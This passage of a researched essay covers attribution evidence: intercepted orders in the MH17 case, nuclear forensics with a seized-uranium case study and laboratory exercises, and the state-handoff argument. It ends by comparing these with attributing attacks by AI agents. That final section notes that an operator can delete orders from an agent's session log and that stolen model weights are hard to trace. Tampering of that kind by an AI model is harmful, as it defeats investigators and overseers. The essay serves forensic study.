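Standing orders would make interception less useful because the important conversation might take place long before the attack. A military could authorise an AI system a year ahead to attack any ship that enters a certain zone, and no one would need to mention the order again. Investigators would have to search old recordings for a conversation that had seemed routine at the time. In the MH17 case, the call about the summit in France came 40 days before the crash, and investigators would have lost it if the SBU had kept its recordings for only 30 days.

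If a system works without a link, like the V2U drones with no modem, its operator cannot signal it to attack or call it back. The absence of a recall signal would then not show whether the operator wanted the attack to continue.

The absence of an order from intercepted calls makes it less likely that one was given only if investigators would probably have overheard it, as in the earlier example of the listening post. In the MH17 case, the lack of intercepted calls from the crew is worthless as evidence because nobody was listening to their phone. The SBU did tap Girkin's phone, and he never mentioned the Buk on it before the launch, but the court still thought it "extremely plausible" that he knew about it. He was at DPR headquarters that morning while Dubinskiy was arranging to deploy the launcher, so someone could have told him in person.

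A change in the amount of traffic may be more informative than silence. If a headquarters that normally sends hundreds of messages a day goes quiet an hour before an attack, its staff may have known what was coming. But they may also have switched to another channel, as Borodai did when Burlaka told him to. The Joint Investigation Team's *Resultaten van het JIT MH17 onderzoek naar de bemanningsleden van de Buk-TELAR* (2023) quotes the court's finding that DPR leaders used secure phones supplied from Russia for some of their contacts. The JIT learned as much as it did partly because, as it put it, not everyone was equally disciplined about security. When software receives its orders over an encrypted link, the encryption does not depend on anyone remembering to switch it on. A government with secret access to the rival's network, such as the NSA had before the Sony attack, might be able to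 read the order there if somebody had written it down.

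## Nuclear forensics: seized uranium and laboratory exercises

The MH17 investigators had hundreds of phone calls, but investigators of smuggled uranium may have only a few grams of powder and the people caught selling it. Nuclear forensics is the analysis of such material, or of the debris from a nuclear explosion, to learn where and how the material was made. Scientists can sometimes date a batch of uranium to within a month, but they cannot determine from the uranium who took it or whether its owner let them take it.

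### What the material shows about its origin

Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this share, to around 90% for many bombs, so the percentage shows how enriched a sample is. Uranium-236 is almost absent from natural uranium but forms in reactors, so a large amount of it means the uranium has been in a reactor. Uranium-234 levels also differ between ores, varying by nearly 20% across natural samples, because groundwater washes out uranium-234 more easily than uranium-238 (Hutcheon, Kristo and Knight, 2015, *Nonproliferation Nuclear Forensics*).

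Impurities can show how a plant processed the uranium. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gives several examples. Traces of iron and chromium may come from stainless steel tools, and traces of chlorine from a water-based cleaning process. Tributyl phosphate, an organic compound, suggests that a plant extracted the material from used reactor fuel.

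The size and shape of the particles are also clues, because they vary with the manufacturing process. The dimensions of a fuel pellet are often unique to one type of reactor. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, adds that smuggled material picks up pollen and cloth fibres that may show where it has been.

Investigators can rarely identify the plant that made the material from one measurement. Each measurement leaves a set of possible plants, and investigators look for one that belongs to every set. Finding both uranium-236 and traces of plutonium tells them little more than finding one of the two, because both form in a reactor. Kristo warns in *U.S. and Russian Collaboration in the Area of Nuclear Forensics* that it will always be difficult to distinguish materials with similar histories from different sites.

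Investigators usually need a comparison sample from a particular plant to identify it as the source. Livermore has signed agreements to obtain samples from companies in the United States and Kazakhstan, and from officials in Tajikistan. Without a sample, scientists can calculate what a given kind of reactor or process should produce, but this is more likely to identify a type of plant than a specific one.

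### Working out the age

Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. A plant that purifies uranium removes the thorium, and new thorium then builds up at a known rate. The amount of thorium therefore shows how long ago the last purification took place, which nuclear scientists call the material's age. Half of any quantity of uranium-234 decays in about 245,000 years. For a sample that is only a few years old, this gives:

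age in years = (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms) × 245,000 ÷ 0.693

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts a half-life into a yearly rate of decay. Suppose a laboratory finds 17 atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of uranium-234. The age is 0.000017 × 245,000 ÷ 0.693, or about 6.0 years. If the laboratory measured the sample on November 1, 1999, somebody purified the uranium around early November 1993.

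An extra month adds only about a quarter of an atom per million, so the laboratory would have to measure the ratio to within about 1.4% to get the month right. It also has to assume that the plant removed all the thorium. If the plant had left one atom per million behind, the uranium would seem about four months older than it was.

Laboratories can check this assumption with a second clock, such as the decay of uranium-235 into protactinium-231. If both clocks give the same age, the plant probably removed both decay products. The American Physical Society and AAAS report that the americium clock often overstates the age of US weapons plutonium, because the plants left some americium in it.

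### Three ampoules of uranium

On May 29, 1999, a border guard at Ruse, Bulgaria, became suspicious of a driver named Urskan Hanifi and searched his car. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, the guard found a receipt for "uranium 235" and then a lead container hidden inside an air compressor. Hanifi told police that he had bought the material in Moldova and failed to find a buyer in Turkey.

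The Bulgarians sent the container to the United States. Smith reports in *Chemical and Isotopic Signatures for Transboundary Nuclear Source and Route Attribution* that it held 4 grams of fine black uranium oxide in a glass ampoule packed in yellow wax. The uranium was 72.66% uranium-235 and 12.13% uranium-236, and contained a little plutonium. It had therefore come from reprocessed reactor fuel.

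The packaging was less informative. The wax contained a pigment that manufacturers rarely use in North America, the paper label contained wood fibres from trees that do not grow there, and the lead did not match American ores. These findings counted against an American source but did little to distinguish a Russian source from a French one.

Livermore dated the uranium's production to October 30, 1993, give or take a month. Security at Russian nuclear plants was poor at the time. Some had stopped paying their guards, and some had no computerised record of how much material they held.

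In July 2001, French police acting on a tip found a similar container in a van in Paris. In June 2011, Moldovan police arrested a lawyer, Teodor Chetrus, in a sting operation in the capital, Chisinau. A former policeman had brought the uranium sample to the city. American and French scientists concluded that the uranium in all three cases came from the same stockpile.

The enrichment levels support that conclusion. The Center for Public Integrity gives 72.65% for the Bulgarian sample and 72.57% for the French one. None of the 13 other seizures of highly enriched uranium it lists with a known enrichment falls between 36% and 87%, so an unrelated batch would have been very unlikely to come within a tenth of a percentage point of the Bulgarian sample. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, the French investigation also found criminal connections to Moldova and links to the Bulgarian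 seizure. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on laboratory measurements.

Investigators reached some conclusions much faster than others. In Chisinau, a Moldovan official used a handheld detector and a reference manual to recognise enriched uranium almost at once. Bellona (2011), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that by September 2011 the United States and the UN were saying that the uranium came from Russian enrichment facilities, but had not said which. About four years later, and 16 years after the search at Ruse, the Center for Public Integrity reported that US officials thought the evidence pointed to the Mayak plant in the Urals.

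Russia has not confirmed this. The Daily Beast's *Uranium Smuggling Arrests in Moldova Revive Security Debate* (2011) quotes a spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, calling the Moldovan story "grandmother's fairy tales". Moldovan police also asked Russia about the suspected leader of the 2011 group, a former Russian officer, and received no answer.

Even if Mayak made the uranium, investigators have to explain how it got out. Isotopes are no help, because the powder would be the same whether a worker stole it or an official sold it. Other evidence favours theft. In 1994, for example, a machinist at another Russian plant told police that he had carried about 3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of the front gate in a pair of protective gloves.

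Nobody has established how much uranium is missing either. The sellers in all three cases said they had more, and US intelligence officials came to believe thieves had taken enough for a bomb. But Livermore scientists noted that the Bulgarian ampoules resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples of each production run. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, said he could imagine someone sweeping hundreds of such samples into a suitcase. A thief who had only those samples could have made the same offers. Courts in three countries have dealt with seven people involved in the smuggling, but officials regard them as middlemen, and the person behind them remains unknown.

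### Practising on known samples

Laboratories can test their methods on material whose history the organisers already know. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, a network of scientists and officials that began in 1996, runs these tests, which it calls Collaborative Materials Exercises. Each laboratory reports after 24 hours, one week and two months.

The samples come from real nuclear facilities, since specially purified ones would lack the irregularities that investigators rely on. In one round, the laboratories had to compare three samples that the organisers had prepared from two sources. *Exercise Celestial Skónis Part 2* describes another round, based on a fictional police investigation. The laboratories received depleted uranium and ingots of cerium metal with traces of weapons-grade plutonium on the surface. They also had to examine radioactive fingerprints,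 cut pipes and marked plastic bags without ruining them as evidence.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2022) reports that 20 laboratories used 36 kinds of analysis in one round. More than 400 people contributed, and the round took over two years to plan and run. Ana Arteaga, a PNNL chemist, said of a more recent round that the progression from the 24-hour reports to the final ones was clearly visible, and that each laboratory approached the same problem in its own way (PNNL, 2026).

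The working group publishes the main outcomes but keeps each laboratory's results confidential, according to *Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Exercise Task Group*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which laboratories gave a wrong answer on the first day and corrected it later. The recommended order of work does show what a laboratory should be able to say by each deadline. The American Physical Society and AAAS set it out for the first day, week and month:

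| Time since the sample arrived | Typical work | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Weighing, photography, radiation measurements, fingerprints | Whether it is uranium or plutonium, and whether it could be used in a weapon |
| One week | Electron microscopy, X-ray analysis, precise isotope measurements | Chemical form, degree of enrichment, main contaminants |
| One month | Chemical separation, measurement of trace impurities | Age, and possible producers or regions |

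The early answers mostly describe the material, and the later ones its origin. An exercise can test both because the organisers know the correct answers. It is a poorer test of whether investigators could identify a plant that had never provided a sample.

### After a nuclear explosion

Speed rarely matters much when police have seized a few grams of uranium. It would matter enormously if somebody had destroyed part of a city and nobody had claimed responsibility. The American Physical Society and AAAS estimated in 2008 how long the main answers would take:

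| Question | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less |
| Did the bomb use uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
| How old was the material, and how did somebody make it? | A week to months |
| What was the design of the bomb? | Weeks to months |

The second answer could shorten the list of suspects considerably if the material was plutonium. At the time, seven countries had exploded a plutonium bomb and another six had enough reactor plutonium to make one, so about 13 countries would be possible sources. More than 40 had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so finding uranium would rule out very few countries.

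Collecting debris would be dangerous, but a sample containing a billionth of the bomb's fission products would be enough for the chemical analysis. Some answers take longer because scientists feed their first results into computer models, which may show that they need new measurements or samples. Some early findings are likely to change. The American Physical Society and AAAS warned that political pressure during this period could lead a government to name the wrong culprit.

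The scientists would also need reference data to compare the debris with. Companies keep the exact composition of their nuclear fuel private for commercial reasons, and governments classify the composition of their weapons material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, holds data on civilian material but not on weapons stockpiles. Even within the US government, some agencies did not share their databases.

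Thirteen years later, the US National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) found some of the same problems. Officials repeatedly told its committee that "the walls would come down" in an emergency, meaning agencies would share their secrets. The committee called this assumption a mistake, because agencies that have never practised sharing classified data may not manage it in a crisis. It recommended a programme to study more foreign nuclear material, though it thought a complete worldwide collection was impossible and unnecessary.

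The committee also found that the United States had let part of its capacity lapse. In 2008 only about 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics at the national laboratories, and a third to a half of them were likely to retire within 10 to 15 years. The Department of Homeland Security paid for graduate fellowships to train replacements, but stopped recruiting students in 2015 because it thought it had met its target. In 2018 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, ended its support for many research programmes in the field to concentrate on Russia and China. The National Academies reported that another agency was taking over the coordinating role and had asked for substantially more money.

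The laboratories had become faster since 2010, when an earlier National Academies report judged that the analysis took longer than desirable. In the exercises behind that judgement, the laboratories knew the date in advance and received fairly good data. The laboratories would have neither after a real explosion, and soldiers might collect the debris without a nuclear scientist, because the rules in 2021 made an expert on the team optional.

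### Could a state give terrorists a bomb in secret?

A state that wanted to destroy an enemy's city without being blamed might give a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that the plan would fail because the victim would work out who was responsible. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary terrorism rather than nuclear laboratories. The argument runs as follows:

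1. Investigators usually identify the group behind a deadly attack. They have done so for 73% of past attacks with high casualties, and for 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.
2. They could easily trace the group to a state, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor.
3. Only one sponsor of terrorism, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.
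4. Leaders who understand this will be as reluctant to give a bomb away as to use it themselves, since either would bring devastating retaliation.

The 97% figure means the odds against the group staying hidden are about 32 to 1, but it covers only identifying the group. If investigators could then trace the group to the state that armed it 80% of the time (an invented rate), they would identify the state about 78% of the time (0.97 × 0.80). A cautious leader would probably still find arming the group too risky.

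Past attacks may also be a poor guide. Many terrorist groups want the public to know what they have done, so investigators often start with a claim of responsibility. A state planning an anonymous attack would look for a group willing to stay silent, and might create a new one with no known sponsor.

The more serious objection is that terrorists could get a bomb or its ingredients without any state intending to help them. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* points out that a state's negligence could have the same result as a deliberate transfer. It counts nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes a similar distinction in its title.

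If terrorists had built a bomb from the stockpile that the three ampoules of seized uranium came from, the debris might have led investigators to Mayak, even though thieves had probably stolen the uranium from Russia. An investigator who ignored the debris and relied on the third step of Lieber and Press's argument might have blamed Pakistan.

Lieber and Press answer doubts about proof with a hypothetical case, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. They ask whether lingering doubts would stop Israel from retaliating if Hezbollah bombed it and Israel suspected that Iran had supplied the weapon. Those doubts probably would not, which gives a state considering a secret transfer a persuasive reason not to hand over a bomb. But a victim that retaliates on suspicion may hit an innocent state, so the argument is much weaker as a way to decide who supplied the weapon.

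### How AI evidence compares

Nuclear material is much harder to falsify than software because its isotopes decay at rates nobody can change. A forger could make uranium look younger by purifying it again, but making it look older would require adding both thorium and protactinium in amounts that indicate the same age. North Korea once mixed plutonium from different production runs, and international inspectors noticed. By contrast, somebody who controls an AI agent's session log can delete an order in seconds.

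Uranium theft and model theft also leave different traces. A good inventory will reveal that uranium is missing from a plant. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and investigators cannot use a model fingerprint to distinguish the stolen copy from the original.

Forensic evidence is also less useful when there are more possible sources. If investigators begin with 40 equally likely countries that could have supplied the uranium in a bomb, and a laboratory result rules out 36, the probability for each of the other four rises from 2.5% to 25%. If 10,000 groups could have run an open-weight model, a clue that also ruled out 90% of them would leave 1,000. Lieber and Press's reasoning by elimination would not work with so many suspects.

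Both kinds of investigator need reference samples that the owners prefer to keep secret. The American Physical Society and AAAS describe a scheme in which countries would share hashes of their nuclear data, so that others could check a sample without seeing the data. Every laboratory would have to record its results in the same format, because the slightest difference changes a hash. A military could likewise deposit a hash of its model's weights. Investigators could then recognise an exact copy, but not a compressed or fine-tuned one.

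A state has some reason to share samples of its nuclear material, since doing so makes it less likely to be blamed for somebody else's. This reason is weaker for AI, where sharing a sample of a model may mean giving away the model.

AI investigators could copy the nuclear exercises more easily. Organisers could give several teams the same disk from an agent's computer, with some of the records altered, and ask them after a day, a week and two months whether the operator had ordered the attack. Gruber and Hilgert's OpenClaw study was a small step towards such an exercise, though nobody had tried to deceive them.

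In both fields, investigators who have identified the source may still not know whether the owner gave the uranium or the model away, sold it or failed to guard it. Uranium carries no record of that decision, so nuclear investigators have to look for it in documents, intercepted calls and the testimony of smugglers. An AI agent may have received its order in writing, so its victim has a better chance of finding the order in the agent's own records, but may find it harder than a nuclear laboratory would to work out where the agent came from.
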